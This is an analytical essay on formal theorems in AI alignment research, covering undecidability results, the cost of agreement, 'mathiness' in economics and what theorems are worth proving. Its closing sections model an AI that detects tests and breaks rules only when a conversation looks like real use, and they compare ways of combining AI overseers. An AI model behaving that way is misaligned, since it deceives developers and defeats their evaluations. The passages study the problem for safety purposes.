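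The proof doesn't depend on the definition of harm or on the system's goals or intelligence. It therefore can't show that alignment is harder than writing a program that never misspells a word, which is easy. Like Mishra's application of Arrow's theorem to chatbots, this is an old theorem with the names changed. Melo and colleagues admit that their article "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI".

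The theorem still rules out a tool that correctly approves or rejects every AI system from its code. But it allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects everything it can't prove safe. Many programming languages come with checkers of the second kind, which reject some harmless programs to catch every error of a certain type.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. This definition excludes a strategy that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones. So they proved only that containment without false alarms is impossible, which is a much weaker claim than their title suggests.

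Majumdar later applies Rice's theorem to agents with fixed budgets of time and computation. Rice's proof needs a program that can run T for however long T takes, which no fixed budget allows, so the proof doesn't cover these agents.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell, of a system already known to be safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns judging all systems, including those not known to be safe. In the paper's own example, "safe" means answering every input, and the modification produces a program that answers only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. (The conclusion does hold for some other modification rules.)

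### All programs and one program

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem is about judging every program, not any particular one. Some papers blur this distinction. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently expressive AI systems will display "undecidable and irreducible behavior". But whether one program halts on one input is always decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer, even if we don't know which.

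Alfonseca and colleagues try to close the gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Its input could then be any program, so whether it will harm humans is undecidable even for this one machine. But a machine can simulate a program without acting on its output. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through every step of a program that ends in "harm someone" without harming anyone.

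Fox also objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, not how it computes. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory could read the secret before it was erased. A self-driving bus that takes too long to choose the least bad crash isn't behaving morally, whatever it eventually chooses. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such properties are decidable, though Fox proves that some of them are undecidable.

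With a fixed time limit, a checker could in principle try every case, because a machine that must answer within 1,000 steps can read only about 1,000 symbols of its input.

### Building from checked parts

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and recommend that developers build new systems from parts they have already proved safe, instead of trying to judge arbitrary systems. Their example starts with an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of calculations and so always finishes. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. Every output of the combined system therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the network does.

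The same design prevents spelling mistakes if the judge is a spell-checker. The two problems differ because good spell-checkers exist, while nobody has a comparably reliable judge of harm. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm spread over several. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe responses together revealed harmful information.

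Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt, because an agent that calls a network in a loop might otherwise run forever. A step counter would ensure this. They claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but it isn't enough on its own. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and print "recieve" if T has finished and "OK" if it hasn't. The program always halts, but whether it ever misspells a word depends on whether T ever finishes.

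Developers also have to limit the length of the input, as Melo and colleagues do in their neural-network example. With inputs of L bits, there are 2^L cases. That number is finite, but even short inputs produce too many cases to check in practice. A 40-character prompt at 8 bits per character has about 2 × 10^96 possibilities.

### Hardness results for finite systems

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search settles the question for any one of them. As with programs, an impossibility result about all computers doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular one, and a developer needs a guarantee only for the computers she uses.

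Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying system might turn into any of the others. But a developer could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. The theorem implies that this rule would sometimes block a harmless change, but not that it would let a harmful one through.

Results about how long checking takes are more informative. Großmann lists several:

- For a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is *NP-complete*, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.
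- For one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, checking simple properties is *EXPSPACE-complete*. The memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the description.

These results don't use anything about alignment either, but unlike Rice's theorem, they distinguish one design from another. Großmann points out that they describe the worst case, and argues that this is the right standard for a general guarantee. That is true of a guarantee covering every network of a given type, but a developer needs a guarantee only for the network she deploys, and she can try to choose or train one that is easy to check.

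### What agreement costs

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) uses complexity theory to study how much communication alignment takes. In this framework, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

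Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of reaching agreement takes at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Precision is cheap by comparison, since cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the minimum.

He also describes a procedure by which perfectly rational agents always reach agreement. If D is the largest number of states in any task, it takes at most on the order of

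M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. With 5 objectives, 10 agents, and ε and δ both 0.1, the minimum is about 1,700 bits, while the second term of the maximum alone is more than 10^13 messages (ignoring constant factors in both). The formulas show a designer what makes agreement more expensive, but they are too far apart to set a budget.

This theorem fails the substitution test too, because the proof would be the same if the objectives were tomorrow's temperatures in M cities. But it relates the minimum work needed to reach agreement to the number of objectives and the size of the group, which a designer chooses. If 20 people and AI systems have to agree on 50 principles, cutting the list to 5 divides that minimum by 10, and halving the group divides it by 4. Nayebi advises developers to settle on a short list of objectives, and the five ranked objectives of his corrigible agent are an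 attempt at such a list.

He also concludes that an exponentially large set of human values would take exponential communication. That is close to relabeling, because it follows almost immediately if every value needs separate discussion. Real values may not need it, since people who have agreed about honesty have probably settled much about flattery.

In a second result, Nayebi constructs cases in which two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, and shows that agents who learn each other's beliefs by sampling need at least on the order of 1/ν samples. If the difference concerns a hazard that arises in one conversation in a million, they need about a million samples. He therefore recommends focusing tests on safety-critical situations. If the same hazard arises in one in a hundred conversations about drug doses, testing those conversations reduces the number of samples needed to about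 a hundred.

Nayebi infers from this result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", which goes too far. Testers may miss a rare flaw in a reward function, but an agent won't necessarily find and exploit it. He also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to reach even loose agreement on one objective. That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, so the agents might agree in far fewer steps.

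The premises don't describe ordinary training well. Nayebi applies the framework to RLHF by treating raters' comparisons as messages. But his agents know how each other's information is structured, hear each other's estimates and revise their own until they converge. Raters usually judge responses separately, and the reward model combines their choices whether or not they agree, much as a Borda count does. RLHF therefore avoids the work of reaching agreement.

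Nayebi defends the framework as a best case, arguing that if agreement is hard for perfect reasoners, it will be harder for real people and AI systems. This is a good argument for anyone who wants agreement in his sense, but developers can settle for a majority. Agreement also differs from alignment, because a group can satisfy his definition by converging on the AI system's mistaken estimate.

The framework better describes a committee that drafts principles for an AI system to follow. Its members hear one another's views and change their minds, and its organizers can choose the number of members and principles.

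## Formalism that added little, and why readers accepted it

Rice's theorem is true, even if some papers on alignment infer too much from it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote equations that had no theorem behind them at all. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) he tried to explain why countries that modernize quickly often become unstable, and he summarized his answer like this:

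- social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social mobilization is the process in which people move to cities, learn to read, buy radios and start to want more than their parents had. Economic development gives them some of what they want. If their wants grow faster than the means of satisfying them, people become frustrated, and those who can't move to a better job turn to politics. Parties and courts can absorb their demands only if those institutions are strong.

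### Taking the equations literally

The mathematician Neal Koblitz objected to Huntington's equations in *Mathematics as Propaganda* (1981). In the Czech translation, *Matematika jako propaganda* (1984), he asks what units the quantities have and whether Huntington would allow ordinary algebra. If he would, social mobilization equals the product of economic development, mobility opportunities, institutionalization and instability.

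Physicists rearrange equations all the time, so the rearrangement itself is reasonable. But if a country has no instability, the product is zero, so the country has no social mobilization either. Nobody who accepted Huntington's argument in words would accept that a perfectly calm country must have no new city-dwellers and no radios.

Huntington replied that the mathematical terms were a kind of shorthand for relationships among things that nobody can fully quantify, according to a social-science association's newsletter (COSSA, 1987). The economist Herbert Simon defended him at greater length in *Unclad emperors* (Simon, 1988), arguing that much reasoning in the social and natural sciences uses only the relative size of quantities, not their exact values. People reason this way from diagrams without knowing the curves' formulas.

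Simon is right that such reasoning is legitimate. On his reading, the first equation means that frustration rises with mobilization and falls with development, other things being equal. But Huntington wanted to explain modernizing countries, where both rise together. Suppose mobilization goes from 40 to 60 on some index and development from 50 to 70. The ratio of mobilization to development rises from 0.80 to 0.86, so frustration should grow. If we instead measure development by the square of the same index, which keeps every country in the same order, the ratio falls from 0.016 to 0.012, so frustration should shrink. If only the order matters, then, the equation can't predict whether frustration will grow or shrink in these countries.

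According to an abstract reproduced in EconoSpeak's *Economists As Bullying Witch Doctors* (2008), mathematicians asked Simon, "Why not use plain English that everyone can understand?" There is no good answer in this case, because the equations mostly relabel the verbal argument and are wrong where they add to it.

Huntington's verbal argument could be tested. He cited an analysis of 62 countries that compared how much people wanted with how much they had. Of the 36 dissatisfied countries, only two were very stable, while six of the 26 satisfied ones were very unstable. The correlation between frustration and instability was 0.50, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. This is some support for the idea that frustration leads to unrest, but none for expressing it as a ratio, since many other formulas would fit equally well.

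In *Socioeconomic Modernization, Political Institutionalization and Instability in European Politics*, Kelley (1972) tested the argument on 27 European societies, using figures such as radios per thousand people, infant mortality and income per head. The predicted pattern did not appear at first. Once she controlled for each country's level of development, a gap between the rates of mobilization and economic growth correlated with instability, but only weakly. She concluded that the model worked for the less modernized countries if it included government repression.

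Kelley compared two rates of change, as Huntington's prose suggests, but Huntington's equation uses the ratio of mobilization to development. If mobilization grows 2 per cent a year faster than development, that ratio keeps rising by about 2 per cent a year. According to the equation, then, a steady gap between the growth rates should produce ever-growing frustration, rather than the steady amount that comparing the rates would imply. Anyone who took the equation seriously would have had to decide which of the two Huntington meant, and bringing out that ambiguity would have been a useful result of the formalization.

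Koblitz's essay also contains three equations he used in teaching that, unlike Huntington's, can be tested against data. All three start from a world population of 4 billion growing at 2 per cent a year, but they differ on whether and how growth slows. They predict 29.6, 7.9 and 9.5 billion people after a century, and 10.9, 7.0 and 7.5 billion after fifty years. The world reached 4 billion in the mid-1970s and had about 8.2 billion people half a century later, so all three were wrong.

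### The vote at the National Academy

Members of the US National Academy of Sciences refused to elect Huntington in 1986 and again in 1987. The mathematician Serge Lang, who led the opposition, accused Huntington in The Harvard Crimson's *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS* of giving "the illusion of setting a scientific stage" for political opinions, including opinions about the Vietnam War. Huntington's supporters suspected that Lang's motives were political. Barron reports in *NAS Rejects Huntington For Second Straight Year* that eleven social scientists in the Academy had circulated a letter defending Huntington's mathematics as useful and appropriate.

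The vote is poor evidence about the equations. Under the Academy's rules, a third of those present could block a candidate, so 177 of the 530 members at a meeting were enough, and nobody outside knows why they voted as they did. The economist Paul Samuelson, commenting for COSSA, also warned against judging one field by another's standards. Oliver Heaviside greatly helped electrical engineering with arguments that pure mathematicians considered sloppy, but engineers could check his answers against a circuit.

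### Rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) is a harder case, because its mathematics is real. They assumed that an addict plans his whole life to maximize his total utility, with later years counting for less. Past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time. The larger the stock, the more he gains from another dose, although the stock may also harm him. He knows all this and plans accordingly.

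For example, suppose a smoker chooses how many packs to buy this month (x) and next month (y). If we leave out the damage to his health, another pack this month is worth 10 − x + y/2 to him, where y/2 is the value the habit adds to next month's smoking. Another pack next month is worth 10 − y + x/2. At a price of 4, he buys 12 packs each month. If he hears now that the price will rise to 7 next month, he buys 10 this month and 8 next month. A smoker who doesn't look ahead ignores the y/2 and buys 6 packs this month, whatever next month's price will be.

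The model predicts that an announced price rise will reduce smoking before it takes effect, and that a lasting price rise will reduce smoking more in the long run than at first. The model does more than relabel because it rules out the view, held by many sensible people, that addicts are short-sighted.

In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the rational addiction model on American cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by about 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. They also found that both past and future consumption helped to predict current consumption, as the model requires.

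In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to milk, eggs and oranges, and found that these also appeared rationally addictive. This can happen with national totals because they change slowly. If a country drinks 100 units of milk one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after, the middle figure is exactly the average of the other two, so they predict it perfectly even if nobody is addicted. Auld and Grootendorst's simulations confirmed that slowly changing data tend to produce such false positives.

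That discredits the test rather than the theory. Defenders have better evidence from Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who in 2001 looked at cigarette taxes that American states had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Smokers responded to the announcement, so at least some of them look ahead. But Gruber and Kőszegi also built a model that predicts the same response from smokers who look ahead but lack self-control, and so keep planning to quit and putting it off.

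The two models imply different policies. If addicts are carrying out their own best plan, the only reason for a government to tax cigarettes is the harm smoking does to others. In the model with weak self-control, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher. The data on announced taxes cannot show which model is right. The conclusion that smokers need no protection from themselves is already contained in the assumption that they maximize their own lifetime utility.

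Ole Rogeberg's *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004) went further, calling such theories poorly interpreted, unfalsifiable and based on wildly inaccurate assumptions. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong for a model that predicts how smokers respond to an announced tax. His criticism fits the welfare claims much better. He thought economists had mistaken displays of technical skill for explanations of how addicts behave, partly because the mathematics made it hard to see what the models claimed about real people.

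### Do equations impress readers?

The mathematician Barry Mazur (2014) offers a general explanation for why such work is persuasive. In *The Authority of the Incomprehensible*, he suggests that people treat some statements as evidence because they can't understand them, whatever the statements mean. Koblitz gives two examples. In the first, the biologist Paul Ehrlich held up a card on American television that read D = N × I, where D is environmental damage, N is the number of people and I is the impact per person. The host, Johnny Carson, said he had never understood much mathematics but that the equation looked impressive. In the second, a student Koblitz knew criticized Huntington's equations in a university seminar, and the professors and other students objected, though some had trouble following her algebra.

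Anecdotes like these come from people who were already annoyed. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science and had his own suspicions, ran an experiment. He paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100 (Eriksson 2012, *The nonsense math effect*). One abstract was about sharing food among foragers, the other about job-seekers with criminal records. For each participant, one of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. That sentence contained an equation that meant nothing in its new setting.

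| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is small compared with the variation between participants, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. But the two largest groups differed by 7.9 points, and chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one experiment in fifty. The result for medicine is very uncertain because it comes from only 16 people. Experience didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

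Eriksson points out that he did not test whether mathematical training causes the difference. People who choose scientific degrees may differ in other ways. Participants were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they had little reason to puzzle over an odd sentence, whereas a referee has more time and a reputation to protect.

Biologists seem to react differently to equations when they decide what to cite. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012), Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson studied 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading journals of ecology and evolution. For each additional equation per page of main text, a paper received 28 per cent fewer citations overall and 35 per cent fewer from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix had no such effect.

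Critics replied in the same journal. One argued that the study could not show that equations caused the lower citation counts, because papers full of equations may be about narrower subjects. Others reached the opposite conclusion to Fawcett and Higginson's, arguing that biologists should learn more mathematics. A later study of physics papers found no link between equations and fewer citations, but Higginson and Fawcett disputed its analysis and reported in 2016 that physicists avoid dense mathematics too.

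The two findings are compatible. Readers can give an abstract a high mark without reading the paper, but they have to read the paper to build on it, so they may well admire the equations and then cite something else.

### Mathiness, and Krugman's defence of models

The economist Paul Romer described how this could damage a whole field in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He used "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols, as real theory does, but connects them loosely. The reader checks the symbols and then accepts a verbal claim that they don't support. Romer compared the result to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Careful theory takes more work than mathiness, so if readers stop checking which one they are reading, authors have no reason to do the extra work, and eventually only mathiness is left.

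*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, identifies the same habit in machine learning. One of its examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. That paper included a proof that Adam works on convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Adam became popular anyway because it worked. Lipton and Steinhardt also list a paper by one of them in which the theorem had little to do with the algorithm.

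Paul Krugman makes the best case for formalism in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that poor countries might need a "big push", with many industries starting at once. Suppose a shoe factory costs 100 to run and would sell 90 worth of shoes if it opened alone, but 110 if a clothing factory opened too and its workers bought shoes. The same is true of the clothing factory, so neither opens alone, even though both would make money if they opened together.

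The argument depends on economies of scale, which economists at the time did not know how to model. Krugman thinks this is why most of the profession lost interest in the argument for decades, until Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a formal version in 1989. He grants that the insistence on models did harm in the meantime, because economists ignored what they couldn't formalize. But the 1989 model, unlike Huntington's equations, made explicit which premise the argument depended on, so other people could vary it.

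### What authors gain by proving the obvious

A researcher who wants to publish has some good reasons to prove an obvious claim. The conclusion is already popular, so few readers will dispute it. The author chooses the definitions and can adjust them until the proof works. A referee can check a short proof in an afternoon, but has no similar way to check what the theorem implies about real systems. A theorem also looks more like a finished result on a CV than an essay with the same content, which looks like an opinion.

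This account is plausible but mostly guesswork. Eriksson's experiment supports one part of it, that some readers rate work more highly when it includes equations. It doesn't show that editors accept more such papers or that departments hire the people who write them. Fawcett and Higginson's figures suggest that an author who wants citations should put the equations in an appendix.

The evidence that readers reward relabeling is even weaker in alignment research. Mishra's version of Arrow's theorem and the papers on undecidability show only that people write relabelings. Some readers clearly do check what the formalism adds. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper noticed how much of the conclusion was already in the conditions, and Turner publicly called his own theorems irrelevant to alignment.

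Training in mathematics or computer science, which many alignment researchers have, helps readers recognize a nonsense equation but is less help with a relabeling. The participants in Eriksson's experiment who were not impressed by his nonsense equation had this kind of training. In a relabeling, every symbol has a meaning and the proof is correct, so a reader who checks the proof for errors won't find any. Conant and Ashby stated their definition of a model openly, yet scientists cited their theorem for decades as though it were about something else.

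A more relevant experiment would give one group of alignment researchers an argument in prose and another group the same argument as a theorem with its definitions, then ask both how confident they are in the claim about real systems. If the theorem adds no premise and rules nothing out, the two groups should be equally confident.

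## Choosing which claims to prove

Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about whether they can learn anything about real AI systems from theorems. The question has become more practical in 2026 because AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and someone has to choose which theorems it should try to prove.

### The dispute over theory

Yudkowsky argued for theory in a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The characters want to land a rocket on the Moon but can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. So they study how to fire a cannonball that circles the Earth, although nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Yudkowsky thinks people are similarly confused about AI. The dialogue illustrates this view but isn't evidence for it, since readers already know that simple laws govern orbits.

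Ngo doubted that intelligence has laws of this kind. He thought intelligence was less like momentum, which physicists can define with one equation, than like evolutionary fitness, which depends on an organism's whole body and surroundings. Abram Demski, who worked on such theories at MIRI, accepted the comparison with fitness but replied that biologists still needed the theory of evolution. Ngo now holds a view close to the one he criticized.

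Rohin Shah objects that theories of rational agents will probably be too imprecise to build on, and there are several layers between such a theory and a trained neural network. By contrast, a programmer who adds two numbers in Python can ignore how the machine stores them, because that layer almost never causes surprises.

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, argues that we can't predict from experiments alone what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. Shah answers that people extrapolate without theorems all the time, even when they make a sandwich. Kosoy thinks sandwiches are a special case, because making one resembles tasks that human brains evolved to do.

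Shah also pointed out that before engineers knew about resonance, they could have proved a bridge safe only by assuming something false. Kosoy replied that a bridge proved safe for a stated range of forces would be safe as long as the real forces stayed within that range, even if the engineer had never heard of resonance. Resonance also appears in the simplest model of a vibrating object. Without friction, a push that bends the bridge by 1 cm when steady bends it by 1/(1 − f²) cm when repeated at a fraction f of the bridge's natural frequency. The bridge bends 1.3 cm at half the natural frequency and about 10 cm at 95 per cent of it. An engineer who tried to prove the bridge safe at every frequency would therefore discover the problem when the proof failed, but she could not prove whether soldiers will march across in step.

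Shah's objection is strongest against theorems meant as the foundation for a whole system, and weaker against a theorem that shows one premise is false, because nobody has to build on that theorem.

Other critics object that every formal argument about AI still depends on an informal argument that its concepts match the ones we care about, and that people accept informal arguments too easily. Defenders reply that recognizing a good definition is easier than inventing one. One critic disagreed, citing AES, a widely used cipher. The critic guessed that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. If alignment is similar, most of the work will be learning to judge definitions.

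### What cheap proofs change

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, though olympiad problems have known answers. By November 2026, AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Srivastava's *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) adds that AI solved several hundred other difficult problems within two or three months.

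Few theorems about alignment are anywhere near as hard. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reports that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch, and *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) says that many mathematicians now routinely use such tools.

Deciding what to prove is harder to delegate. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his own theorems. As soon as he thought of it, he knew it was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was finding concepts that made it easy to state. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), part of a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, good conjectures and definitions matter at least as much as proofs, but the project has no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI produces them.

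Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to automate much of alignment research, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It thinks machines can learn this kind of judgement but don't yet match the best human researchers. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant found many alignment problems either ill-defined or too hard, and wanted people to make them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI.

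The human advantage may not last. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* recounts. While Levine was writing his survey, AI models generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, but someone still has to choose among them.

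People also make mistakes when they turn a claim into a formal statement, and a proof checker can't catch these mistakes. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that corrected 118 of the 371 human-written formal statements in one benchmark.

No simple rule for comparing statements would solve this. Min and colleagues give the example of a formula for the area under a curve, which equals 1/4. "The area is positive" and "1/4 is positive" are mathematically equivalent, but most people would not accept the second as a translation of the first. If all provable statements counted as equivalent, 1 + 1 = 2 would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

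When proofs are easy to produce, so are theorems that only relabel an intuition. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) suggests that telling significant discoveries from correct but uninteresting statements may become one of the defining skills of mathematical research. Seven questions, drawn from the cases in economics, voting and alignment, can help make that distinction.

### Seven questions to ask before starting

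Researchers should be able to describe in advance a result that would count against their claim. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the definitions until the proof works. The exception is a claim whose direction is certain but whose size is unknown, such as a claim about how much average utility RLHF can lose. In 2026, AI refuted the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Schneier explains in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so they had generally tried to prove it. A researcher can now ask an AI system to work equally hard on a claim and its negation.

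If a theorem has a premise that someone could deny and check in a real system, people who disagree about the conclusion have something to measure. In the off-switch game, for example, they can measure how often humans press the switch by mistake. Impossibility theorems often lack such a premise. Arrow's independence requirement is something a society may or may not want, so no experiment can tell us whether it is true.

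*Does the conclusion hold under other reasonable definitions?* In one example, four coloured lights were enough to reverse a prediction of the power-seeking theorems. When proofs take little effort, a researcher can test a claim under five definitions instead of one. A conclusion that changes can still be informative if the author reports what changes it. For example, Martin and colleagues found that lowering every reward by the same amount can make an agent seek death.

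*Would the proof show what the conclusion depends on?* An unreadable proof would help an engineer little more than Rav's oracle. AI proofs can be hard to learn from. Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Research Highlights* (2026) reports that about thirty mathematicians graded AI solutions to ten new research problems in October 2026 and found quick progress but clear gaps in exposition. A researcher can partly compensate by removing one premise at a time and asking for a new proof or a counterexample. Readability matters less when people only want a certificate, for instance that a chip multiplies correctly. Min and colleagues say that existing tools usually handle such proofs and that the bottleneck is specifying what the chip should do.

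One reason to choose a claim is that proving it would yield a threshold, a procedure or a counterexample, which are the results people can most easily use. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

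Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a theorem by Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and they do cooperate. This assumes that they have unlimited time to search for proofs. Levine wants to know how long the proofs must be, which would turn a theorem about what is possible into "a budget". A theorem with no numbers can still be worthwhile if it exposes a hidden premise, as Arrow and Debreu's did.

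One test of a claim is whether its proof fails when an irrelevant property replaces the one of interest. The proof that no program can recognize every harmful system also shows that no program can recognize every system that makes spelling mistakes, so it teaches us nothing specific about harm. A general theorem that fails this test can still be worth proving if it relates quantities a developer can choose or measure, such as Nayebi's lower bound on the communication needed to reach agreement.

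*Has the author written down the translation back?* If the work makes any claim about real systems, the author should name the systems the theorem is meant to cover, the premises they are supposed to satisfy, and the evidence that would show they don't. Otherwise readers will supply their own translation, as many did with the good regulator theorem. A theorem about safety is most useful when people trust its premises more than they trusted its conclusion before it was proved. For example, in an online discussion of safety proofs, one commenter was willing to switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true, even though the conjecture is unproved.

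### Models that recognize tests

One candidate is the claim that a model that can tell it is being tested will behave better in tests than in use. If this is true, good test results are weak evidence of safety. Resolution calls for principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to situations they can't.

The claim that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test depends on an unstated premise about the model's motives. Recognizing a test allows a model to behave differently, but doesn't determine whether it behaves better. A model with no wish to break rules will behave well in and out of tests, and a model that thinks nobody can get hurt in a test might behave worse there.

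To add that premise, suppose a model gains 1 by breaking a rule in real use and loses 9 by breaking it in a test, because its developers then retrain it. Half of its conversations are tests, and it guesses which ones with accuracy a.

- If a is 0.85, a conversation that looks like ordinary use still has a 15 per cent chance of being a test. Breaking the rule has an expected gain of 0.85 and an expected loss of 1.35, so the model behaves well everywhere.
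- If a is 0.95, the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected loss is 0.45. The model breaks the rule whenever a conversation looks like use, which happens in 95 per cent of real conversations and 5 per cent of tests.

The model starts to behave differently in tests and in use when its accuracy at recognizing tests reaches 0.9. If only one conversation in a hundred is a test, a model with low accuracy breaks the rule everywhere, including in tests, where developers can see it. It behaves better in tests only when its accuracy exceeds about 0.92. In both cases, a model that is only moderately good at recognizing tests behaves the same in tests and in use.

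To check the premise that a model weighs the consequences of being caught, researchers can tell it that more of its conversations are tests. If the premise is true, the model should break fewer rules in conversations it thinks are real, whereas its behaviour may not change if it has only learned a habit.

The claim also depends on what "can tell" means. If it means that the model behaves better in tests, the claim is circular. If it means that the model answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation above applies only to a model that acts on its guess, and this one might not.

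The proof passes the substitution test because it stops working if we replace "in a test" with "on a Tuesday". The model isn't punished more on Tuesdays. The proof does still work for drivers who know where the speed cameras are, so it seems worth looking at existing work on inspections before proving anything new.

A more useful theorem makes no assumption about the model's motives. Suppose half of all conversations are tests and the other half are real use, and no method can tell which is which more than 55 per cent of the time. Then the model can break rules at most 10 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. If the difference were 30 points, anyone could guess "use" when the model broke a rule and "test" when it didn't, and be right 65 per cent of the time, above the assumed limit. The only other assumption is that the model has no information from outside the conversation.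 The result also holds for average harm, as long as the harm one conversation can do is limited.

This theorem fails the substitution test, since the same limit applies to how often the model mentions cats. But developers can estimate the 55 per cent figure by training a classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. However, a more capable model might detect differences that the classifier missed, which would make the estimate too low. A limit of 10 percentage points is also too weak if one broken rule could be a disaster. To limit the difference to one conversation in a thousand, developers would need tests that no method could tell from real conversations with more than 50.05 per cent accuracy.

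### Several overseers

The claim that several independent overseers are safer than one looks even easier to prove. Suppose each of three AI overseers misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If "independent" means that their errors are statistically unrelated, all three miss a harmful action only one time in a thousand. This follows from the definition of independence, so the proof adds no insight.

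Whether three overseers are safer also depends on how they combine their verdicts:

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 10% |
| Three, any one can block | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three, the majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three, any one can approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

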